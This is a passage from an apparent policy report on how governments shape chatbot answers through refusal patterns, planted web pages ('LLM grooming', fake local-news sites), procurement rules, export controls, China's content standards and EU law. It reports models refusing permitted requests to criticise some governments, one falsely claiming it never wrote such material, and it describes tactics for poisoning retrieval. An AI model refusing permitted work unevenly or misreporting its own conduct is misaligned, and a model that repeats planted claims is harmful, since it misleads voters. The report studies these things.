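| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
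| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet wrote all five flyers the Board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Some of its refusals included the claim that it never produced such material about any political leader.

The Board could not determine why this happens. It suggests that training data, post-training and deliberate restrictions could each contribute, though its results fit some of these explanations better than others.

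Favourable state media in the training data seems a poor explanation. The requests were in English, where state media from these countries should have less effect. When the models did give an opinion, they were also less likely to recommend supporting the restrictive governments than the permissive ones. But other text could teach a model to treat a subject as dangerous or forbidden. For example, much of what people write about insulting the Thai king mentions prison. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté law, which makes insulting the monarchy a crime, when it refused to write a flyer against the king.

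Caution about users' safety fits more of the results. Models refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks, and handing out a flyer at a protest is riskier than sharing a limerick. Models answered 232 times that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, and 57% of the explanations for those answers mentioned risk. They gave the same answer about permissive governments 145 times, and 12% of those explanations mentioned risk. These percentages are only suggestive because, as the Board points out, a model's explanation does not reliably show what caused its answer.

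DeepSeek is plausibly complying with speech laws on China, but deliberate compliance with foreign speech laws is a less convincing explanation for the American developers' results. If Google had a policy of respecting lèse-majesté laws, both of its models would probably follow it, yet Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests. Compliance also doesn't explain the results for Taiwan, which has strong protections for free speech. Claude Sonnet refused 47.5% of requests to criticise Taiwan's authorities, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Perhaps the model had learned to treat anything to do with Taiwan as sensitive because of the dispute with China.

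For the American models, the most likely explanation seems to be that they apply general caution from post-training unevenly. One way to check would be to ask for a flyer against the Thai king for a protest in Brisbane. The Board's request placed the protest in Thailand, where demonstrators face real danger. If the models refused just as often for a protest in Australia, concern for the user's safety would be a much weaker explanation. The Board also wants developers to disclose the government requests they receive, which would help show whether any restrictions are deliberate.

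If caution is the main cause, a government that jails its critics gets some protection from criticism abroad without publishing anything. The protection is patchy, since a user could switch to Grok, and developers have replaced most of the models the Board tested.

### Planting pages for chatbots to find

Text usually takes months to get from a website into a trained model, but a page that a chatbot retrieves can affect an answer the same day. Retrieval matters most for recent events. In *Inside AI's election news diet* (2026), Miyazaki and Thompson point out that a model's training stops well before polling day, so current information about a race has to come from pages the model retrieves.

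The best-known attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites that published 3.6 million articles in a year. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, believes the network aims to influence chatbots rather than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). When NewsGuard asked chatbots about false claims the network had spread, a third of the answers repeated them. Researchers use the term "LLM grooming" for this tactic of flooding the web with falsehoods in the hope that models will learn or retrieve them.

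Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted that the grooming was working. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had relied on obscure ones, and had not separated answers that repeated a false claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. They asked four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland 13 questions, five of them taken from NewsGuard, and collected 416 answers. Only 34 cited a Pravda site, and four of those used it to support a false claim. Nearly all the citations were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers blamed the citations on "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search turns up whatever else exists.

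Others have since run similar tests. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), investigated Russian state media in chatbot answers, and Ridl, a site about Russian affairs, summarised the results. The American think tank FDD (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine and on tensions over Taiwan. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The results seem to contradict each other because each test counted different things.

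| Test | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Repeated a false claim from the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Supported a false claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Cited a Pravda site | 8% |
| ISD, October 2025 | Showed a pro-Kremlin narrative or linked to such a source | 18% |
| FDD, October–November 2025 | Contained state-aligned propaganda, by FDD's definition | 57% |
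| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | Did not fully debunk a false story | about 25% |

FDD's figure is the highest largely because its definition is broad. The sources it counted most often included Pravda, *China Daily*, Turkey's Anadolu Agency and Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds. A chatbot that cites Al Jazeera on Gaza has not necessarily repeated anything false. FDD also ended every question with an instruction to cite sources.

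NPR's test is the most informative because it included a comparison with ordinary search. Chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, and they cited state-controlled sites about as often. Someone who switched from Google's links to a chatbot would probably see less foreign propaganda, at least in English. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both chatbots and ordinary results. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's debunked fewer than half. Far more people see these summaries than use chatbots, so the summaries may be the more serious weakness.

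### Does planting work, or does it only fill gaps?

Propagandists can fill a data void on purpose, so the existence of one does not rule out manipulation. A Lawfare article argues that state-backed outlets imitate legitimate media and tailor their pages to search engines, often mainly to get false claims into AI models. Ridl sees no contradiction between NewsGuard's results and those of Alyukov and colleagues, because false stories tend to do well on obscure subjects until they attract enough attention for someone to rebut them.

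The practical effect depends on how many people ask about subjects that reliable sources neglect. Few people ask chatbots about secret biological laboratories in Armenia, one of the Pravda stories that Alyukov and colleagues used, but many voters ask about candidates for Congress, and local newspapers often publish little about them.

Someone took advantage of this before the 2026 midterms. In a test described in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat, Sean McCann, first and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon presents itself as a local news outlet, but all 16 of its stories are about McCann. It is one of 37 similar sites, most of which promote Democrats. NPR could not find out who runs them, and the House Democrats' campaign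 committee denied involvement. *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those NPR collected. That is a far higher rate than Alyukov and colleagues found for Pravda, and running 37 websites costs much less than publishing millions of articles.

An openly run website has also become a source for AI answers. Ben Torres Ezrick used AI agents to compile information on thousands of candidates for a site called the Ballot Brief, which he designed partly for chatbots to read. In tests for the *Washington Post*, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75% (Duncan and Schaul, 2026, *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*). Ezrick was trying to inform voters, but a government or party could copy his method for other purposes.

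So planting pages works on subjects where little else has been written, and a small operation can do it. It is much less effective on subjects that journalists and researchers cover well, such as the Ohio voter's question about tariffs, where a planted page would have to compete with many price studies and news reports. None of these tests measured whether the citations changed anyone's vote.

Developers can also limit the influence of planted pages by choosing sources carefully. Google's products, for example, avoided promoting the partisan sites that ChatGPT cited. Fact-checkers can help by publishing on topics that have few reliable sources. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that models do worse when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. He and other researchers have found that models may do much better on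 such questions if their training data includes fact-checks.

Influence through training text is harder to detect and undo than influence through web pages that a model looks up when it answers. An answer that uses a planted page usually links to it, but a phrase learned in pretraining comes with no link, so audits of citations will miss it. A developer can block a website in minutes, but removing the effect of particular training text tends to damage the model.

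### Which governments gain most?

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, phrases its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language with little other training text that few people use elsewhere. Governments that control the media can meet all these conditions. They can give every newspaper the same wording and discourage anyone from publishing a different account. Their outlets are also usually free to read, while many independent newspapers charge readers and some are suing developers to keep their articles out of training data.

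By this reasoning, a government like Turkmenistan's should have great influence over what models learn in Turkmen, because it controls the press and few people write the language anywhere else. But that influence would reach only a few million people. Arabic and Spanish have far more readers, but many countries share them, so no single government controls most of what people write in either language. Russian is also widely used outside Russia, including in Ukraine, where much of what people write in it is hostile to the Russian government. That government may therefore have more reason than China's to plant web pages for models to learn from.

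China probably gains most overall, because it tightly controls a very large share of the text in a language with more than a billion speakers. However, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not officially offer their chatbots in mainland China, where people mostly use Chinese developers' models. Changes in American models' answers are therefore more likely to reach Chinese speakers elsewhere, including in Taiwan. In the Llama experiment, the effect of mainland scripts on other forms of writing was largest for the traditional characters that Taiwan uses.

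People in so many countries write in English that no government comes close to controlling the English text models learn from. Democratic governments can still have some influence by publishing useful information in a consistent form. In a smaller study of vaccination schedules, Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies also influence models' answers, again most clearly in languages spoken mostly in one country. The US government's price statistics may similarly affect what a chatbot tells the Ohio voter about tariffs, but their influence is diluted by everything economists, journalists and importers write about the same prices.

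## Which governments can direct AI developers by law, purchasing or pressure?

A government that dislikes what a chatbot tells voters about tariffs can go directly to the developer, rather than publish more text and hope that the next model learns from it. China's government requires companies to control what their chatbots say about politics, and they largely comply. The US government probably cannot lawfully impose such a requirement on products that the public uses, but it has more leverage than any other government over the developers with the largest audiences. It buys from them, it can sue them, and in June 2026 it made one of them withdraw its two best models. The European Union has the most elaborate AI law of the three, but little of it concerns slanted answers.

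### What the US government can require as a customer

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), permits federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma. It covers only what the government buys and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market.

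Vendors can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results, so a developer may not have to change any of the model's answers. If an agency finds a violation, the vendor gets time to fix it. If the agency then cancels the contract, the vendor pays for removing the model.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued by the White House budget office, turned the order into purchasing rules. Every vendor must supply basic documents about its model and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to comply with another government's regulations. The rules exempt national security systems and expire after two years unless the budget office extends them. The Department of Energy (2026)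 passed them on to its contracting staff in May.

Industry has already softened some of the proposed terms. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares two drafts of a standard clause from the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies. After companies objected to the March draft, the June draft dropped its reference to DEI and required written notice before an agency cancels a contract. It also exempted models embedded in common commercial products such as word processors, so the clause might not cover Copilot in Word.

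These rules could still affect what the public reads. Running one model for the government and another for everyone else costs money, so a developer might adjust the model that both use. Nobody seems to have measured whether this has happened. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias within four months of the order, possibly in response. Anthropic may also have influenced the government, since the budget office's example of a bias test, pairs of prompts on political topics, resembles the test Anthropic had published a month earlier.

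The money involved has been small so far, since the large developers offered agencies their chatbots for a dollar or less, but losing the government's goodwill can cost a developer much more. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department has since fought in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). The dispute was about military uses of Claude, not its political answers, but developers now know that refusing a government request about answers could lead to a similar fight.

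### Can the US government police slanted answers?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, wants to address ideological slant in AI products used by the public. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement, which its commissioners had voted 2–0 to publish (Federal Trade Commission, 2026). According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies lead consumers to expect accurate and objective answers, so a company that secretly steers its answers towards some other goal is deceiving them, which the FTC Act prohibits. The law firm Steptoe notes that, according to the FTC, consumers accept AI answers unchecked more than 90% of the time.

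The FTC could call it deceptive if a developer trained its model to play down evidence that tariffs had raised prices for the Ohio voter. It would generally not object if the model did so only because its sources were poor. The developer could reduce its legal risk by disclosing the slant prominently enough to change what users expect.

The FTC also objects to companies that change answers under political pressure or to comply with state laws. It mainly targets a Colorado law that can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes, and argues that federal law overrides such state laws where they conflict. Taken literally, its theory would also apply to a developer that quietly changed its answers to please the White House.

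A policy statement does not bind anyone by itself, so the FTC would have to bring and win a case. It also does not seem to have adopted a final version of the statement. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026) notes that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and that the real one concerns a company that exaggerated what its product could do. In *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) thinks the Oversight Board's tests of refusals show a more serious problem. The ten models tested refused 45% of requests for material critical of China's authorities.

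The main legal obstacle is the First Amendment, which prevents the government from restricting speech because of the view it expresses. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue in comments to the FTC that developers make editorial choices when they train a model, much as a newspaper does when it selects stories. They rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that social media platforms express themselves when they choose and arrange other people's posts. The groups argue that nobody would regard it as ordinary consumer protection if the FTC ordered newspapers to print a disclaimer whenever they put ideology ahead of accuracy. They accept that the purchasing rules may be lawful, because a government can generally decide what speech it pays for.

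This argument is persuasive for contested political judgements but weaker for specific commercial promises. The groups accept that the FTC can pursue specific false statements that cause concrete commercial harm. OpenAI has promised that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If that turned out to be false, the FTC could probably act without deciding which answers about tariffs are neutral.

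Courts have also not settled how far the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025, in an early ruling in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the output of Character.AI's chatbots as protected speech. If other courts took the same view, Congress and the states would have more freedom to regulate what chatbots say.

Officials can also apply pressure without winning a case. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta, complaining that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested such answers might be deceptive, which is close to the FTC's later theory. Answering such a demand takes lawyers and time, so a developer might prefer that its model refuse to rank presidents.

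The US Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech for them. But users can rarely prove such coercion. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, decided a few weeks later, the Court rejected a challenge to federal pressure on social networks because the plaintiffs could not show that this pressure had caused the restrictions they complained about. A chatbot user would find this even harder to show, because someone whose post is removed at least has evidence of the removal.

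### Can the US government stop a model's release?

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) describes this as a 30-day pathway with classified testing. The order expressly rules out any licensing requirement.

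Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of Mythos. The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The government said it knew of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. According to *The Cairo Review*, Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials to it. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, probably because it could not reliably tell which were foreign. Both models returned on 1 July.

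OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, it initially gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that these steps amount to licensing, whatever the order calls them. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system for approving models "opaque, almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported.

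A formal licensing system would be on weak legal ground. According to an analysis in Just Security, the courts would quickly block it unless an existing law authorised it or Congress passed a new one. But a court can only rule if someone sues, and a developer that needs the government's cooperation for its next release has reason not to. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out in October that the administration had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

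Export controls can stop people from using a model, but they cannot make its answers more favourable to the government. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers in exchange for permission to release it. It cites no case of this, and both known interventions seem to have concerned hacking and other security risks. Still, the administration has publicly objected to the content of AI answers and has shown that it can delay a release. Its silence about the framework makes it hard to rule out that the two are connected.

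Controls work less well on open-weight models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its parameters, so export controls help only at certain points in the process. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. It is unclear whether publishing the parameters counts as speech, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way.

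The June withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, and most Claude users could switch to an older version or a competitor, so it probably had a negligible direct effect on public opinion. Control over releases matters more for decisions about advanced AI itself, because it determines when anyone outside the developer and the government can use the most capable models.

### China's rules for answers

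Since August 2023, China has required generative AI services offered to the public on the mainland to uphold "core socialist values" and has banned them from producing content that incites people to subvert state power or undermine national unity. The rules exempt research and companies' internal tools. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company has to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

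A national technical standard, which replaced a similar document in November 2025, sets out how companies put this into practice. They have to keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions that the company has marked as unacceptable. It should also refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of acceptable questions, which includes some about China's political system, history and national heroes. A developer therefore cannot satisfy the standard by training its model to avoid politics altogether, because the model has to answer some political questions in ways the regulator would accept.

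Since September 2025, China has also required labels on AI-generated content, some visible to readers and others hidden in a file's metadata so that platforms can detect them. These labels could help people recognise synthetic videos or articles, but they don't show when a political restriction has shaped an answer.

China's economic planning agency announced on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Until such a law passes, the rules on AI systems' answers remain spread across regulations and standards, which the authorities can revise more quickly than a law.

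*The Cairo Review* lists cybersecurity reviews, government purchasing, access to computing power and informal guidance from officials among the Chinese government's other ways to influence developers. It expects Beijing to keep steering private developers rather than take them over, because their success depends on talented engineers, foreign users and the freedom to experiment. If the government controlled them too tightly, it would get models that followed its rules but that fewer people wanted to use. This gives it more reason to leave developers free in their technical work than to let their models answer accurately about Tiananmen Square.

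There is good evidence that Chinese developers' models answer questions about Chinese politics differently from other models. Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton put 145 such questions to models from China and elsewhere, and published the results in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%. When Chinese models did answer, they tended to write less and make more mistakes. For example, one described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

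Refusals like these could come from the rules or from training on text that censors had already filtered. Pan and Xu tried to separate the two by asking each question in both Chinese and English. The differences between Chinese and foreign models were larger than the differences between languages, which suggests that developers' own decisions play a large part. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese developers may also choose different English training text. The models are now old, but more recent tests of DeepSeek by the Oversight Board and by Waight and colleagues suggest the same.

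An incomplete or inaccurate answer may do more to shape what people believe than a refusal, which at least shows the user that something is missing. No experiment seems to have measured how much either changes the views of people in China, who also get news from censored media and may already know which subjects are sensitive.

### What European law covers

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

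Most of the slant researchers have measured does not meet these conditions. Velez and colleagues' altered chatbot hid its purpose, which sounds deceptive, but it barely changed people's views. Even a more persuasive version might be legal, because changing someone's opinion on basic income is not obviously a significant harm. The ban also requires an effect on behaviour, so a chatbot that misleads people about tariffs without changing what they do would probably be lawful.

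Another set of duties applies to general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to document new models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

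The training data summary could help researchers study the influence of state media, because large developers have to list the most important websites they collected text from. The list would show whether a developer used a newspaper's own site, but it would miss most copies of China's state-coordinated articles, which appear on other websites.

A code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that they should always assess, and defines it to include the strategic distortion of beliefs among large populations or important decision makers. This is the closest the EU comes to regulating the kinds of influence compared here. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that did not sign must still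 obey the Act, but they can show compliance in another way.

The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence elections or voting as "high-risk". Their developers will have to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and the member states agreed in May to postpone them to December 2027. The delay makes little difference to ordinary chatbots, because their developers do not intend them to influence votes, even if the chatbots sometimes do.

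The Digital Services Act may matter more. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. These duties already apply to Google Search and X, including the AI features built into them. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualised images that Grok produced. ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. In early 2026 the Commission was still considering whether to designate it as a service subject to these duties. Designation would give outside researchers a legal route to data that they now have to collect with browser extensions.

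National regulators can draw attention to slanted chatbot answers even when they cannot order a change. Before the October 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority tested voting advice from four chatbots. In 56% of cases, the chatbots ranked one of the same two parties first, the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, often regardless of the test voter's stated views. The authority advised people not to use chatbots to choose a party and called on developers to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice.

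Chatham House, a British think tank, doubts that the EU will use its powers forcefully. It says the EU is retreating from regulation because of industry pressure and fear of an American backlash, and notes that the code of practice is not binding. It puts the money set aside to implement and enforce the AI Act at €1 billion, compared with the $527 billion that large cloud companies expected to invest in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, since a regulator can fine a company without matching its spending. A shortage of technical staff is a more serious obstacle, because the Commission cannot easily dispute a developer's account of its model without testing it.

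### Britain, India and the Gulf states

Britain's advantage is its expertise in testing AI models. The government committed £100 million over two years when it set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests unreleased models by agreement with developers. The institute's researchers also helped run the 2025 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Britain can therefore influence what governments and developers believe about AI, but the institute has no power to block a release or change a model's answers.

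India has a huge market, with 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, according to Sam Altman. Two years earlier, Gemini had told a user that some experts called Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist. A minister accused Google of breaking Indian law, and Google apologised and called the chatbot unreliable on current events. The government then issued an advisory asking companies to get permission before releasing undertested AI models, but dropped the requirement two weeks later after start-ups and investors objected. The episode suggests that India can get a foreign developer to respond quickly to a single embarrassing answer, but meets resistance when it threatens access to AI in general.

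The Gulf states offer AI developers money and sites for data centres. Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic, and OpenAI is a partner in a large computing complex in Abu Dhabi. In a 2025 memo published by *Wired*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the prospect of further investment could give Gulf governments some soft power over the company. There is no good public evidence that any Gulf government has used such influence to alter a model's answers. The US government limits their leverage, because they need its permission to import the most advanced chips.

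### What do governments ask for in private?

The rules and disputes described so far all became public. A government's phone call asking a developer to make its model more careful about a president would not appear in any register. The Oversight Board tried to find out about such contacts by sending freedom of information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK. Board member Asare-Kyei (2026) describes the results in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*.

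The Board asked whether each agency had contacted AI developers to obtain users' prompts or the answers they received. It also asked whether the agency had asked for a model to produce or withhold particular information, or to promote or avoid particular opinions. None of the agencies gave the Board what it asked for.

| Response | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Held no such information or had no relevant policy | 12 (all six in Brazil, the one in Germany, three in India, and the UK's Home Office and Ofcom) |
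| Claimed exemptions for commercial confidence and trade secrets | India's Election Commission |
| Had no policy, and would neither confirm nor deny holding other information | London's Metropolitan Police |
| Said the request would cost too much, then did not answer a narrower one | UK technology department |
| Gave no formal response | South Africa's communications department |

Asare-Kyei writes that the requests "were all declined", which is a little unfair to the 12, since an agency that has never contacted a developer has nothing to disclose. But an agency with no policy on such requests may still have made them, and officials may not record informal conversations. The Election Commission's answer is the most intriguing, because it would be odd to claim commercial confidentiality over information that does not exist, although agencies sometimes cite an exemption without checking what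 they hold.

Developers reveal little more. Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many government requests for user data they receive, how many they comply with and how many accounts are affected, but these counts mostly measure police work. OpenAI also publishes a policy on requests to remove or restrict content, under which it may tell users about a request unless the law forbids it. According to Asare-Kyei, almost nothing is public about the substance of governments' dealings with developers. To learn how governments influence AI models' answers, outsiders would need to know which government asked for a change, which subject it concerned and whether the developer agreed.

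US agencies can find out more than the public because they can ask vendors about changes made for foreign governments. No US rule gives users the same information about changes made for the US government. The Board's requests did not include the US or China, the two governments with the most leverage.

### Which government has the most influence?

Judged by the factors set out earlier, a government's influence varies with the kind of belief. The table compares the governments on three of those factors. It omits average change in belief because nobody has measured it for any of these tools.

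| Government | Reach through developers | Discretion over political answers | Decision weight, through control of releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | over 1 billion people a week through ChatGPT alone | low by law, uncertain in practice | highest |
| China | over 500 million users at home, plus users of its open-weight models abroad | very high at home, lower abroad | high for Chinese models |
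| European Union | about 450 million residents | low | moderate, through fines and market access |
| India | at least 100 million ChatGPT users | moderate for single answers | low |
| Gulf states | small at home, potentially wider through investment | unknown | low to moderate |
| United Kingdom | about 70 million residents | low | low, but its tests inform those who decide |

China ranks first for deliberate influence over political answers. A state-run research centre counted 515 million users of generative AI in China in June 2025. If the Chinese government's discretion over the political answers they receive is 0.9 out of 1, and a given slant would change beliefs equally in both countries, the US government would need a discretion of about 0.46 over ChatGPT's billion users to have the same influence. It would need 0.23 if the real audience of American chatbots is 2 billion. A discretion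 of 0.1 seems a more reasonable guess for the US, given the First Amendment and the lack of any proven case in which federal officials changed a public chatbot's political answers. A few successful secret requests from officials would justify raising that guess.

The United States ranks first for influence over the transition to advanced AI. American developers make the most capable models, and the government has shown that it can delay their release or restrict them to users it knows about. These decisions affect which companies, officials and researchers can use the best systems, which decision makers in other countries also depend on. Because this report is mainly about the transition, the US also ranks first overall, with China second.

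The EU ranks third. Its law could force developers to publish more about training data and manipulation than any other government has, and they may find it simplest to publish the same information everywhere. The EU would move closer to the first two if the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act and used its new enforcement powers. India probably ranks fourth in influence over what the public believes about politics, and Britain probably ranks fourth in influence over what officials believe about AI. The Gulf states are the hardest to rank because an investor's influence may never become public.

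## Which epistemic communities are believed, and by whom?

Governments tend to believe experts when officials do not understand a problem, the experts broadly agree, and some of them work for the government or advise it. Officials are uncertain about AI, but the experts disagree about what it is, how fast it will advance and which harms matter. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI have had the most visible influence on governments, though more on the wording of official documents than on binding rules. The American public trusts independent experts much more than it trusts AI companies, but it doesn't share most AI experts' optimism.

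### How scientists moved governments around the Mediterranean

Haas's *Introduction* (1992), the article that defined epistemic communities, explains their influence in three steps. Officials are uncertain how badly a problem will affect them or which remedy would work, so they ask experts for advice. The experts give them an account of cause and effect, which can change what officials think is in their country's interest. Experts who then gain posts in ministries and international bodies can build their views into rules that outlast the original alarm.

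Haas's best-known case is pollution in the Mediterranean, the subject of his 1990 book *Saving the Mediterranean*. In the early 1970s the coastal governments feared that the sea was dying, but they did not know how polluted it was, where the pollution came from or how far currents carried it. Many officials worried mainly about oil from tankers. Algeria's government suspected that environmental controls would hold back its industry.

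The UN Environment Programme brought marine scientists together and gave laboratories in poorer countries equipment and training. Governments that distrusted French measurements could then rely on measurements from their own scientists. The scientists argued that most of the pollution came from land, through rivers, sewers and factory outfalls. Governments adopted an action plan in 1975 and a convention in 1976, along with agreements on dumping and oil emergencies. In 1980 they added an agreement on pollution from land, which was much more expensive to control.

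Haas's main evidence is a comparison between countries. Those where the scientists gained access to decision makers, including Algeria, became the plan's strongest supporters. This suggests that the scientists influenced policy, but a government that already wants to act may be more likely to appoint scientists who agree with it.

Haas accepts that the distribution of power between states strongly limits what experts can achieve. In the same special issue, John Ikenberry studied the economists who helped plan the post-war economy and found that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict. Decisions about releasing advanced AI are not removed from political conflict. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) adds that most later research focuses narrowly on scientists and single cases, which makes it hard to tell how often experts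 fail.

Getting governments to sign a plan is also different from getting them to carry it out. Frantzi and Lovett, in *Is science the driving force in the operation of environmental regimes?*, treat the two separately for the Mediterranean plan, because the experts who helped create it did not necessarily control how officials ran it.

### When an industry pays for doubt

Tobacco companies found a way to stop the same process. When research in the early 1950s linked smoking to cancer, they set up a committee to fund research of their own. They only had to convince officials that scientists still disagreed, not that cigarettes were safe. An executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." Some of the research the companies funded was good science about other causes of disease, which helped them by drawing attention away from smoking.

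*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how some of the same people later questioned the evidence on climate change. Oil companies had good evidence themselves. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023 that Exxon's scientists had predicted warming of about 0.2 degrees per decade, roughly as accurately as academics did, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was.

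In Haas's terms, the tobacco companies prolonged officials' uncertainty and made the experts seem more divided than they were. This is easier than building agreement, because a government that is unsure usually leaves things as they are. The companies were disputing a finding that independent researchers had largely settled. Many questions about advanced AI are still open, so disagreement among AI experts is not by itself a sign of manipulation.

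### The communities competing to define AI

| Community | Central claim | What it accepts as evidence | Main funders | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment researchers | Very capable AI could pursue goals nobody intended, and people might be unable to stop it | Theory, and experiments in which models deceive people or resist oversight | Philanthropists, developers, some governments | Developers and officials |
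| "Normal technology" researchers | AI will change society over decades, and people can stay in control | The history of earlier technologies, and data on real use | Universities and foundations | Policymakers and journalists |
| Researchers on present harms | AI already discriminates against people and exploits them | Audits, documented cases and the accounts of people affected | Foundations and universities | Regulators, civil rights groups and journalists |
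| Forecasters | Explicit probabilities are more useful than confident opinions | Accuracy once the outcome is known | Philanthropists and clients | Officials, funders and AI researchers |
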